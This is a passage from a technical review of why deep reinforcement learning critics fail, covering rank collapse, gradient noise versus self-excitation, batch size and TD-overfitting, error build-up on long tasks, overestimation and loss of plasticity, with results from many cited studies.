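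Much of the original link between feature rank and returns depended on the activation function. A ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input, and it is dead if it outputs zero for every input. Each dead unit removes a possible direction from the features, and higher learning rates produced more dead units. Across 256 configurations on two games, rank and returns correlated strongly in networks with ReLU units but not in networks with tanh units, which can't die this way. ReLU networks with severe rank collapse did tend to have poor returns.

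Other results show that neither a high rank nor the absence of bootstrapping is enough for good performance. When Gulcehre and colleagues heavily weighted an extra loss for recognising altered copies of the same screen, it prevented rank collapse but lowered returns. Behaviour cloning, which only imitates the recorded actions, also lost rank at high learning rates. With default settings, it had a higher rank than a deep Q-network but got lower returns. Gulcehre and colleagues also froze a partly trained agent and let a copy of it keep learning from the frozen agent's play. Training the copy on Monte Carlo returns raised its rank, but its performance still fell, though in most games by less than under Q-learning.

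Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) later reached a similar conclusion for online agents in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*. They ran 612 training runs on simulated robots, with wide critics and 2 to 16 updates per environment step, and stopped a run when its critic's loss or values exploded. On HalfCheetah at 16 updates per step, over three quarters of the units in the layer they monitored were nearly inactive and the rank had collapsed, but returns kept rising and none of these runs exploded. Periodically resetting the critic raised returns further, so the collapse may still have limited performance.

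Rank was still somewhat useful as a warning sign. On a walking task where 31 of 64 runs exploded, Bu and colleagues measured how well different early signs separated those runs from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The drop in rank after learning began scored 0.79, early growth in predicted values scored 0.78, and the share of inactive units scored 0.38. Since rank and predicted values changed at about the same time, these figures don't establish which caused the failures.

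Two other papers report higher effective rank alongside better performance, but neither isolates a cause. *R2R2* (2026) improved a simulated humanoid's running at 20 updates per step and kept the effective rank higher. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), deeper networks had lower ranks and lower returns, but they also had more inactive units and vanishing gradients.

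### Is noise the cause?

The DR3 theorem assumes that Gaussian noise is always present. But as in supervised learning, the noise from random batches disappears when the network fits its targets exactly. Some noise would remain if the targets were random, for instance because the policy samples its next action at random. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the true noise covariance is generally unknown. The proof also requires the noise and $G$ to act along matching directions.

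The theorem also leaves out the target network. In a grid world, updating the target network every 10 steps instead of every 5 lowered the dot products, but much longer delays raised them sharply. Kumar and colleagues had expected less frequent updates to help, and they do not explain the increase.

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) also dispute the starting point in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, objecting that critics in practice seldom get close to zero loss. The losses after the good checkpoints were small, but the semi-gradient critics that Fujimoto and colleagues trained on the humanoid had Bellman errors far from zero, so the theorem does not describe critics like those.

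Yue and colleagues propose another cause, self-excitation, which needs no noise. They follow the list $u$ of TD errors on the dataset after the policy's preferred actions have settled. With very small steps, it changes as

$$u \leftarrow (I + \eta A)\,u, \qquad A_{ij} = \gamma\, \nabla Q(x_i')^\top \nabla Q(x_j) - \nabla Q(x_i)^\top \nabla Q(x_j)$$

If $A$ has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, the errors grow, because raising a prediction raises its target by more. For the single recorded pair in the earlier table, $A$ is −0.1 when $b = (1,0)$ and 1.7 when $b = (3,0)$. These are the missing-pair values of $R_{\mathrm{TD}}$ with the sign reversed. In general, the diagonal entries of $A$ sum to $-R_{\mathrm{TD}}$. The two theories therefore concern the same gradients but differ on how those gradients become harmful.

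Yue and colleagues attribute the problem to how ordinary networks extrapolate. In a two-layer example, an update at one point changed the prediction at a distant point about 4.5 times as much as at the point itself. In robot control, a critic like this tends to give the highest values to extreme actions, which then enter the targets. For a small network trained with plain SGD, they used their theory and data from steps 450 to 500 to predict that its values would become infinite at step 605, and training broke down at that step. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network, prevented such divergence. Adding the DR3 penalty to another offline method gave no substantive benefit, despite a thorough search over the penalty's strength.

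Self-excitation is a strong explanation for exploding values, but a weaker one for agents that get worse while their average predicted value stays stable, as in several of the DR3 experiments. The analysis of self-excitation also leaves out the moving-average target network and does not extend to online learning. One conjecture is that noise and self-excitation can both act in the same run, where noise brings the critic to the edge of stability and self-excitation then makes its values explode.

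A direct test would change only the noise. The Atari experiments by Settai and colleagues came close, because the runs with and without added noise used the same transitions and starting weights. The noise made only a modest difference, but Settai and colleagues did not measure feature dot products. The proof by Li and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because their setting uses separate networks, which makes the gradient dot product across a backup zero.

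### Too little similarity or too much?

Bengio and colleagues found that TD updates did little to reduce the loss on neighbouring states, and Lyle and colleagues found that deep Q-networks came to update states more independently. DR3, by contrast, describes features that are too strongly linked. These findings can all be true of the same network, because they concern different pairs of states.

Suppose two recorded pairs have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the next pairs in their targets, both missing from the data, have gradients $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$. An update on one recorded pair has no effect on the other, as in a table. But it raises the prediction in that pair's target three times as much as the pair's own value. This critic generalises too little between recorded pairs and too much across each backup. Its features still use both available directions, so the problem does not show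 up in its effective rank.

The measurements also differ in other ways. Bengio and colleagues mostly measured how an update on one state changes the loss on another. This effect can be weak or harmful even when the two states have very similar features, if their TD errors differ in sign. A dot product between feature vectors ignores these signs, and it can grow just because the vectors get longer. Co-adaptation was clearest after long training on a small fixed dataset, whereas Lyle and colleagues counted independent updates in agents that were still collecting data.

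Two findings are harder to reconcile. Lyle and colleagues found that the number of independent updates in deep Q-networks rose during training. Kumar and colleagues found in 2020 that the number of active feature directions fell, including in online agents when they took many gradient steps per unit of data. Both trends could occur in one network, because the first number depends on every layer and on the optimiser, while the second describes a single layer. It is still unclear whether they do, and whether gradient noise drives either trend.

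## How much of the failure comes from poor training targets?

Even a perfect optimiser will produce wrong values if it fits wrong targets, and in TD learning the targets contain the network's own errors. In several experiments, changing how the targets are built had large effects on accuracy and returns, so poor targets probably explain much of the failure on long tasks. But critics that take many gradient steps per unit of data can also fail to fit their targets, so poor targets don't explain all of the failure.

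### Larger batches and TD-overfitting

The batch size is the number of transitions each gradient step averages over, so larger batches make the steps less noisy. If gradient noise were the main cause of bad critics, larger batches should help. In their 2025 scaling study, Fu and colleagues tried batch sizes from 4 to 4,096 on simulated robot tasks, with networks 256 to 4,096 units wide.

On the humanoid crawling task, larger batches generally lowered the training TD error, but the held-out TD error levelled off or rose in networks 256 or 512 units wide. Wider networks tolerated larger batches and had lower TD errors on both training and held-out transitions.

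This rise in held-out error is called TD-overfitting. Here the small networks overfit, whereas ordinary overfitting is mainly a risk for networks large enough to memorise noise. The proposed explanation is that a small network can't correct one prediction without disturbing others. When the target network updates, the disturbed predictions enter the new targets, and the held-out error can rise. A large batch makes this worse because it moves the network more accurately towards poor targets.

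They also fitted a rule for the largest batch size that avoids TD-overfitting:

$$\tilde B(\sigma, N) \approx \frac{a}{\sigma^{\alpha}\,(1 + b\,N^{-\beta})}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the update-to-data ratio, $N$ is the model size, and the other constants are positive. The best batch size grows with the network, up to a limit, and shrinks as the network is updated more often per unit of data. At a ratio of 8, it varied about 40-fold between the smallest and largest networks. Even when the batch size was up to 16 times too large or too small, TD-overfitting only slowed learning and didn't prevent it. Batches 8 to 16 times larger than the predicted best needed about 30% more data to reach the same performance, and batches 8 to 16 times smaller needed about 52% more.

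### The passive critic

A small network might have a high held-out error because it produces bad targets or because it can't fit good ones. To separate these causes, Fu and colleagues trained a second network, the passive critic, alongside the main critic. The main critic was trained with TD learning as usual and guided the agent. The passive critic was trained only to predict the main critic's targets, and its predictions were never used to compute targets or guide the agent.

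Even a passive critic 2,048 units wide did badly when the main critic was 512 units wide, and its held-out error could rise during training or fall only slowly. Passive critics of 512 or 1,024 units fitted the targets of a 2,048-unit main critic quite well, and their held-out error fell. Widening the main critic helped much more than widening the passive one, so a limited ability to fit targets was not the main problem for small networks.

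The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the targets. The main critic also trains the actor, so changing the critic's width changes the agent's behaviour and the data it collects. Training both main critics on the same recorded data would be a cleaner test. A passive critic that accurately copied wrong targets would also score well.

### Do small batches help in general?

In 2023, Obando-Ceron, Bellemare and Castro found in *Small batch deep reinforcement learning* that smaller batches can help. They trained QR-DQN, a deep Q-network that predicts the distribution of returns, on 60 Atari games. With a batch size of 8 instead of the usual 32, it did significantly better on 38 of them. Changing the learning rate did not reproduce the gain. Neither did splitting each batch of 32 into four separate steps, so an interaction with the Adam optimiser probably doesn't explain it. Adding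 random noise to the targets at the usual batch size did help, although the benefit varied between games.

These results are evidence against the idea that gradient noise generally harms critics. In the games that Obando-Ceron and colleagues analysed closely, smaller batches made the updates noisier but the feature vectors shorter. The noise theory in *DR3* would suggest that noisier updates make the vectors longer, although it concerns critics that have already converged to a perfect fit.

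The results agree only partly with TD-overfitting. Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that the smaller batch still did better when they made their networks' convolutional layers four times as wide. This counts against Fu and colleagues' suggestion that small batches helped in earlier work because the networks were small. Small batches also helped only with multi-step targets, which add up several real rewards before the network's prediction. A standard deep Q-network gained nothing from small batches until the researchers gave it three-step targets. If bootstrapping were the whole cause, using more real rewards should have made batch size matter less. One possible explanation is that multi-step targets from a replay buffer include the effects of older, worse actions, and larger batches fit this bias more closely.

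Park, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming*, found a sharper decline in offline learning. On two large simulated mazes, two TD methods reached the goal at most 4.9% of the time with batches of 2,048, and never with batches of 4,096. Their published success rates on these mazes were already low, at 4% to 23%. A critic trained by solving a linear program over the recorded transitions, without regression to a moving target, improved from 17.4% to 39.9% on one of the mazes when its batch size rose from 256 to 4,096. Large batches therefore don't harm every kind of critic, but this one also never uses out-of-sample actions, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters. The paper also cites a 2026 finding that large fixed batches harm TD learning across network sizes, which would mean that wider networks don't fully solve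 the problem.

### How small errors add up

As an earlier section showed, a value error is the discounted sum of all the Bellman errors ahead. Suppose a critic's prediction differs from its target by 0.01 at every step, in an environment without randomness. The mean squared TD error is then only 0.0001. The error in the first state's value depends on the length of the task and on whether the errors share a sign:

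| Errors of 0.01 at each step | Value error over 10 steps | Value error over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Same sign, no discount | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Random signs, no discount | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Same sign, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Random signs, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The rows with random signs give the typical (root-mean-square) error. Discounting limits the total error, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ it also reduces the weight of a reward 1,000 steps away to almost nothing, so long tasks need a discount factor closer to 1. Using more real rewards in each target before bootstrapping also limits the total. With 64 real rewards per target, 16 backups cover 1,000 steps. If each backup still had an error of 0.01 with the same sign, the total without discounting would be 0.16 instead of 10.

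The errors add up only if they persist. They would all vanish in a table trained to convergence on complete data. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) lists limited networks, unfinished training and the target network's delay as reasons why they remain.

### The combination lock

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simple task called the combination lock. Its states form a line, and each has two actions. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the other sends it back to the start. The agent gets a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the end. Each state's correct action is set at random, so the network has to memorise them and can't infer one from another. The task therefore tests how errors build up, not how well a critic generalises to new states.

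They trained deep Q-networks with one-step and 64-step targets on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. The data covered every state-action pair, so missing data could not explain the value errors. The two methods had similar TD errors, but the one-step network's value errors were much larger, and its performance fell faster as the lock grew. The value errors also grew with distance from the end, as the sum predicts. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks did little to help the one-step method.

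*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a later version of the experiment, in which the one-step critic's value error grew about a thousandfold between 512 and 4,096 states. If the error added at each step had stayed constant, making the task eight times as long would have increased the total error at most eightfold. The errors at each step must therefore have grown too, perhaps because a million updates were too few for information to travel back through the longest lock.

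### One billion transitions

Park and colleagues also tested whether more data and larger networks would solve long tasks. They generated datasets of 1 million to 1 billion transitions for four simulated robot tasks, including moving eight cubes and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. To make the tasks easier to learn, they gave the agents precise state measurements instead of images and removed goals that might require generalising beyond the data.

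None of the four standard offline methods solved every task, even with a billion transitions, and all failed completely with the eight cubes. Success rates often stopped improving well below 100%. The researchers enlarged one method's networks up to 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train. Larger networks helped on some tasks, but performance still often levelled off and sometimes fell. Poor data coverage is an unlikely explanation, because the same methods could solve versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripted policy.

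Only two of the four methods used TD learning, however. Behaviour cloning, one of the other two, has no value targets, so its failure must have another cause. Park and colleagues suggest that the best action becomes a more complicated function of the state and goal as tasks get longer. Behaviour cloning did much better on some tasks when one network chose intermediate goals and another chose the actions.

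The best evidence about targets comes from a narrower comparison, in which Park and colleagues replaced one actor-critic method's one-step targets with multi-step ones and kept the network size and the rest of the training objective the same. This substantially improved the method's success rate on many tasks, including with the largest dataset, but none of their methods mastered all four tasks.

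### Longer backups have their own bias

A multi-step target includes the rewards that followed the recorded actions. If some of those actions were bad, the target is too low for a policy that would have chosen better ones. Xu and colleagues combine this bias with the build-up of one-step errors in an approximate formula for the error at the start of a task without discounting:

$$\text{error}^2 \approx \frac{H}{n}\,L + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^2 H^2 A^2$$

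$H$ is the length of the task, $n$ is the number of steps per backup, and $L$ is the mean squared TD error. $A$ is the average loss from taking a recorded action instead of the policy's choice. Longer backups shrink the first term but increase the second. The formula treats the TD errors as random, with at most weak correlations between steps.

With $H = 1{,}000$ and $L = 0.0001$, one-step targets give an error of about 0.32. 64-step targets reduce it to 0.11 if recorded actions lose an average of 0.0001 each, but raise it to 0.99 if they lose an average of 0.001.

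To test the second term, Xu and colleagues added occasional wrong actions to the combination-lock data. When only 0.2% of actions were wrong, 88% of the recorded 64-step sequences still had none, but the 64-step critic's error rose sharply. Each wrong action sends the agent back to the start, which can set it back 4,096 steps in the longest lock. The one-step critic was unaffected.

Results on a harder task also show both problems. In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) trained agents on a humanoid maze that signals success only at the goal, thousands of steps away. Agents trained with one-step targets never reached the goal. Four-step targets raised the success rate to 38.4%, but with 64-step targets it was only 6.1%. The researchers then kept the one-step targets and added penalties for predictions that contradicted the rewards along a recorded sequence. For example,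 the predicted value at the start of a sequence should not be lower than the rewards collected along it plus the predicted value at its end. With 64-step sequences, this raised the success rate to 75.7%.

Xu and colleagues instead let the length of the backup vary. Their method extends a target through a recorded action only if the critic assigns that action at least as high a value as the best of several alternatives sampled from a model of the recorded behaviour. On the lock, it had lower errors than both fixed lengths. On six groups of robot tasks, it succeeded 74% of the time on average, compared with 49% for eight-step targets. Yet 77% of its targets spanned only one step, and none spanned more than six. The same method without this check did worse than every other TD method in the comparison, so choosing where to extend a target mattered more than extending it far. The check relies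 on the critic's rankings, though, so an inaccurate critic may cause the method to extend the wrong targets.

Chung, Lee and Oh (2026) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* that multi-step targets from recorded data also make it unclear which policy the critic is evaluating. They train a model to predict where the current policy would be several steps later, and build targets from its predictions. Across 100 tasks, this gave a 14% higher average success rate than the best competing method. The model can be wrong about actions missing from the data, so they sometimes use recorded actions in its training too.

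### Choosing the highest of several noisy predictions

In the humanoid maze, every reward is −1 or 0, so no true value can be above 0. In 14 of 15 one-step runs by Abraham and colleagues, the average prediction rose above 0 and kept growing, with values above 900. Errors add up fastest when they share a sign, and the design of Q-learning produces such errors.

The maximum in the training target tends to pick actions whose values the critic overestimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each prediction is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other. Each prediction is right on average, but the higher of the two is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5. The highest of four such predictions averages 0.875.

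Bootstrapping then multiplies this bias. If every state has two such actions, no rewards and the same persistent noise, the average prediction $b$ settles where $b = 0.99\,(b + 0.5)$, which gives 49.5, although every true value is 0. Actor-critic methods have the same problem even without an explicit maximum, because the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly.

A common remedy is to train two critics and use the lower prediction in each target. If the critics' errors in the two-action example were independent, taking the lower prediction for each action and then the higher of those two results would give −0.125 on average, a slight underestimate. But critics trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, which taking the lower prediction does not correct.

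### Critics that can't fit their targets

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) found that this remedy was not enough when agents trained heavily on little data. Their agent collected 1,000 random transitions on a task where a robotic finger spins an object. It then took 25,000 to 100,000 gradient steps without new data, using the lower of two critics in its targets. The predicted values were reasonable at first but then exploded, even for state-action pairs in the collected data. Agents that took more of these steps were slower to start learning afterwards.

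An earlier study attributed this kind of failure to overfitting on early experience. Hussing and colleagues argue that an overfitted critic should at least predict its training data correctly, which these critics did not. In ordinary training on a humanoid running task, with 32 updates per environment step, the values also exploded at unpredictable times, and the critic's training loss became very large when they did. In these runs the optimiser failed to fit the targets, whatever their quality.

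Poor targets may still have started the explosion in values. When Hussing and colleagues penalised the actor for straying from recorded actions during the extra gradient steps, the values grew much less, though still too much. This supports the view that overrated out-of-sample actions help to cause the explosion. The researchers also suspect Adam, because its running averages of past gradients may keep pushing predictions upwards after a bad update. Adam's average of squared gradients rose along with the values, but the researchers call their evidence for Adam's role preliminary. Rescaling the critic's last hidden features to a fixed length stopped the explosion in the finger task, so the network's architecture matters too.

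Fu and colleagues report that even in less extreme training, networks of any size rarely fit their targets fully because the targets keep changing. This supports Yue and colleagues' objection to the *DR3* theorem, which assumes zero training error. The sum of Bellman errors applies to any critic at any point in training, whatever its training error.

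## What does changing data do to a network's ability to learn and generalise?

A critic's targets change as its predictions change, and an online agent's data change with its policy. These changes can harm a network in two ways. The network can become less able to fit new targets, which keeps its training error high. Or it can fit them as well as a new network would, but do worse on unseen data. Researchers use "plasticity loss" for both effects, but only the second combines low training error with poor generalisation. The best evidence for the second effect comes from image classifiers, because experimenters can control how the data change and measure training and test error separately.

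### Classifiers that start from an earlier solution

When new data arrive, continuing to train a network from its current weights, called warm-starting, should take the least computation. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on a random half of an image dataset until they converged, then on the whole dataset, and compared them with networks trained on the whole dataset from random weights. On CIFAR-10, both versions of an 18-layer network fitted the training images perfectly, but the warm-started one was less accurate on new images. The table gives the accuracy on held-out images for several of their tests.

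| Images | Model and optimiser | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18-layer network, SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18-layer network, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 18-layer network, Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN | 18-layer network, Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logistic regression, SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |

Logistic regression lost less than a percentage point of accuracy when warm-started. Its loss is convex, so it has no separate valleys for training to settle in. In the earlier linear regression example, the starting weights determined which of many perfect fits training reached. Warm-starting seems to have a similar effect in deep networks, where it leads to fits that generalise worse.

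A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to harm generalisation. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size let warm-started networks close the gap with new ones, but training them then took about as long as training from scratch. Their final weights also had little correlation with their starting weights, so they generalised well only after training had largely erased the first solution. Penalising large weights narrowed the gap but did not close it. The method that worked, called shrink and perturb, multiplies every weight by a constant below 1 and adds a little noise before each new round of training. In warm-started networks, new images produced much larger gradients than old ones, and shrinking the weights made the gradients more similar in size.

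### Temporary changes with lasting effects

In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) changed the data gradually, as happens when an agent learns. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 epochs (passes through the data). They altered the training data during the first 1,000 epochs, gradually reducing the alterations, and used the full, correctly labelled dataset for the last 1,500.

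| Training data during the first 1,000 epochs | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Random labels, redrawn every epoch | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Fixed wrong labels, corrected a few at a time | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small set of images that kept growing | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All four networks had almost the same training error, and 1,500 epochs of good data did not undo the damage. The growing dataset did the most harm even though its labels were always correct. It also most resembles reinforcement learning, where an agent at first sees only states near its starting point.

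Igl and colleagues suggest that a network tends to reuse features it already has, even when others would suit the new data better. They tested this in two phases, training first on a fixed mixture of altered and unaltered data. To measure how useful the first-phase features were, they retrained only the last layer on the full dataset. Features that gave about 30% accuracy barely affected the final network, while features that gave about 60% caused a marked and lasting drop in its test accuracy. If the network had become less flexible, for instance because many of its units had died, the less useful features should have done at least as much harm. A new network trained to copy a damaged network's predictions on the training images recovered normal test accuracy, so the damage was in the features rather than in those predictions.

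In reinforcement learning, Igl and colleagues periodically distilled the agent into a new network, which then replaced it. On six ProcGen games with 500 training levels each, this raised PPO's average return on new levels. In Climber, the return rose on new levels but not on the training levels. However, distillation can also improve generalisation when the data never change, so these results support the explanation less directly than the classifier experiments do.

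Changing data may harm larger networks less. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, first trained image classifiers on randomly labelled images and then mostly on correctly labelled ones. Narrow networks ended up less accurate than equally narrow networks that had started with the correct labels. The order made almost no difference in wide networks, although it did affect language models with up to a billion parameters.

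### Too much training on early experience

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues argued that agents overfit their first experiences and then fail to learn from later ones. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), a common off-policy method for robot control, to train a four-legged robot to run. One agent collected 100 transitions and took 100,000 gradient steps on them before normal training began. It had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

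Nikishin and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether the problem was poor data. An agent that took nine gradient steps per environment step performed badly. When they gave its replay buffer to a newly initialised agent with the same settings, the new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected adequate data but could not learn from it.

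To remedy this, they reset some or all of the network's layers to random weights at regular intervals, while keeping the replay buffer. Returns dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps. The table gives interquartile means over tasks. Atari scores are on a scale where 1 is human performance, and robot scores are out of 1,000.

| Method and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
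|---|---|---|
| SPR, a data-efficient Q-learning method, on 26 Atari games | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| SAC on simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, which learns robot control from images | 569 | 762 |

Resets helped more when agents took more gradient steps per unit of data. At 32 gradient steps per environment step, resets more than doubled SAC's performance. They made little difference on a running task that SAC already solved reliably. Emptying the replay buffer as well as resetting the network greatly harmed performance.

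The temporary drops in return after a reset could be dangerous for a real robot. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) avoided them by alternating between two networks, so that one acts while the other, freshly reset, learns from the shared buffer until it is ready to take over. Across four robot tasks and two update-to-data ratios, average return during training was about 12% higher than with ordinary resets. Shrinking both networks until their combined size matched that of a single network made almost no difference, so the extra capacity doesn't explain the gain.

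The buffer experiment is good evidence that the fault lay in the trained agent, but not that the agent had overfitted, because Nikishin and colleagues measured returns in these experiments rather than errors on training and held-out transitions. A reset also removes poor features, dead units, large weights and exploded values together, so its success doesn't show which one caused the harm.

### Why a network stops fitting new targets

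In the narrower sense, a network has lost plasticity if it can't optimise its objective as well as a newly initialised network could. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used this definition and found several mechanisms that can each cause the loss.

**Inactive units.** Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, scored each unit $i$ in a layer of $H$ units by its average activation relative to the rest of the layer:

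$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. If four units have average activations of 2, 1.5, 0.45 and 0.05, the layer's average is 1, and only the last unit is dormant at a threshold of 0.1.

In deep Q-networks, the share of dormant units rose steadily during training, and faster with more gradient steps per unit of data. Sokar and colleagues changed the targets and the data separately to find the cause. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, the number of dormant units fell when the labels were fixed but rose each time the experimenters shuffled them. In offline Q-learning, where the data never change, dormant units still accumulated, but their number fell when the network was trained on fixed random targets instead. Changing targets therefore seem to be the main source of dormant units. In the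 experiments by Igl and colleagues, by contrast, a changing set of correctly labelled images harmed generalisation most, which is another reason to treat the two effects separately.

Removing dormant units during training did not change the agent's returns, so the units were contributing nothing. Sokar and colleagues then tried reviving them by giving each one new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero. This hardly changes the network's immediate output but lets the unit learn again. On 17 Atari games, it prevented the collapse in performance that deep Q-networks otherwise suffered at high update-to-data ratios. This is direct evidence that dormant units can limit learning, but they don't always, since Bu and colleagues' HalfCheetah agents kept improving with most of one layer nearly inactive.

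**Units that become linear.** A ReLU unit whose input is always positive passes it on unchanged. It still has a gradient but no longer helps the network represent anything nonlinear. Lyle and colleagues trained a network to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, then reshuffled the labels. The network first had to unlearn its confident predictions, and the large gradients at this stage pushed many units' inputs up or down for every image at once. Some units died and others became linear. Changing the labels gradually, 1% at a time, did little harm, even when the total number of replacements was the same.

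*Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) traces the downward push on preactivations to the units' bias weights and the average of their inputs, and tests this by blocking those paths. It does not cover networks that keep the same output layer across tasks, as critic networks usually do.

**Growing weights.** In a network with normalisation layers, making the weights longer need not change the output, but it makes each update smaller relative to the weights. If the output doesn't depend on the length of the weights at all, the effective learning rate is

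$$\tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\ \text{for gradient descent}, \qquad \tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\lVert w\rVert}\ \text{for Adam, approximately}$$

Doubling the length of the weights cuts the effective learning rate to a quarter for gradient descent and to a half for Adam. When Lyle and colleagues repeatedly changed the labels on CIFAR-10 over 15 million steps, weights grew in every architecture that lost plasticity. The correlation between weight growth and plasticity loss is imperfect because a network whose units have all died has no gradients, so its weights stop growing.

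**Loss of rank.** Networks that had lost plasticity for different reasons all had overly similar gradients for different inputs. In the earlier two-state example with fixed targets, when the gradients had an inner product of 0.99, training corrected the average of the two predictions 199 times as fast as the difference between them. Such a network can shift all its predictions together but is slow to learn the differences between them. Lyle and colleagues mainly treat this similarity as a symptom, because it is hard to control directly during training. They tried three methods that act on the features or the shape of the loss, but none was consistently better than simpler remedies.

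**Large target offsets.** Suppose an agent sees a random image at each step and earns 1 for naming it correctly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the right answer is worth 100 and every wrong answer 99, so the critic has to predict a difference of 1 on top of an offset of 99. Lyle and colleagues isolated the effect of such an offset by training networks on fixed random targets plus a constant, and then on new targets. The larger the constant, the worse the networks learned the new targets, even though the targets had not changed during the first phase. The networks appeared to encode the offset in a single direction of their features, which then dominated the others. Layer normalisation reduced the effect but did not remove it.

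The experiments varied the offsets directly, but tested the other mechanisms mostly by applying remedies. Layer normalisation keeps the units' inputs in a useful range, and a penalty on large weights limits their growth. Together they prevented most of the plasticity loss in the classification tests. In Atari games, however, the weight penalty interfered with learning, and layer normalisation alone brought only modest gains. No single measurement reliably indicates plasticity loss. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2024) cites earlier work showing that each proposed indicator correlates negatively with plasticity loss in at least one experiment.

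### What delayed generalisation has to do with it

The mechanisms above explain why training error stays high, but not why a network with low training error generalises worse. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this worse generalisation resembles grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and much later begins to generalise. The paper argues that in both cases the network fits the data with unsuitable features and has to replace them. These features come from the random starting weights in grokking and from earlier training after a change of data.

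The first experiments used addition modulo 117, where 100 + 50 gives 33. A small transformer trained on 20% of all pairs of numbers usually got every training example right within 1,000 steps, but could take far longer to answer new ones correctly. This delayed generalisation, called grokking, often goes along with shrinking weights, so the experimenters tested whether the shrinking was necessary by repeatedly rescaling the weights to a constant length. With a high enough learning rate, the network still generalised, and did so quickly. Generalisation therefore depended on the size of the updates relative to the weights, not on small weights as such.

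This was not enough in every architecture. With layer normalisation, the constant-length network generalised only after the researchers also added a penalty that kept the inputs to its attention mechanism small. With the penalty, they could trigger generalisation after several hundred thousand steps by raising the effective learning rate, which they call re-warming. A peak rate of 0.01 changed the features and produced generalisation, but 0.001 did neither.

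In a repeat of the warm-start experiment on CIFAR-10, networks trained on 10%, 50% or 100% of the images for 70 epochs and then on all of them for another 70. Networks with re-warming and constant-length weights reached the same test accuracy whichever subset they started with. Raising the learning rate without controlling the length of the weights changed the features less and left a gap in test accuracy. This fits Ash and Adams's observation that warm-started networks generalised well when they ended far from their starting weights. Re-warming also worked when it was triggered automatically by sudden changes in the loss.

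Results in reinforcement learning were mixed. With one update per four environment steps, raising and lowering the learning rate in cycles gave higher returns than resets or a constant rate in most of the Atari games tested. But it did about as well as lowering the rate once, so raising it again may not have mattered. With more updates per unit of data, cycling helped deep Q-networks in several games but made training unstable in others, such as Seaquest. Cycling early and then keeping the rate low gave large gains for both deep Q-networks and Rainbow.

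The classification results support the proposal well, because they measure both feature change and test accuracy. The Atari results measure returns in the training games, where a better learning-rate schedule could help for many reasons. The first deep Q-network experiments also did not hold the weights at a constant length, so they did not fully control the effective learning rate.

### New experience in a growing buffer

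A growing replay buffer can also slow learning by diluting new data. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, analysed a form of Q-learning that fits the whole buffer after each episode, starting from the previous solution. After $k$ episodes, the newest one makes up $1/k$ of the data. The previous solution already minimises the loss on the older data with the old targets, so the gradient there is zero. At the start of the new round, this leaves

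$$\text{gradient} = \frac{1}{k}\,(\text{gradient on the newest episode}) + (\text{effect of changed targets})$$

The first term has a weight of 10% after 10 episodes but only 0.1% after 1,000. Wu and colleagues argue that such weak gradients can leave training stuck near saddle points, where the loss is almost flat. They also point out that random starting weights almost always give a large network full-rank gradients, but weights inherited from earlier training may not.

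Both results show less than the paper claims when it describes them as causes of plasticity loss. The lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that the rank collapses. The $1/k$ decay of the whole gradient requires fixed targets, which in this analysis are certain only at the last step of an episode, where there is no later prediction to bootstrap from. The decay would also occur in a table of values, which has no features to lose, so it isn't necessarily a loss of the network's ability to learn.

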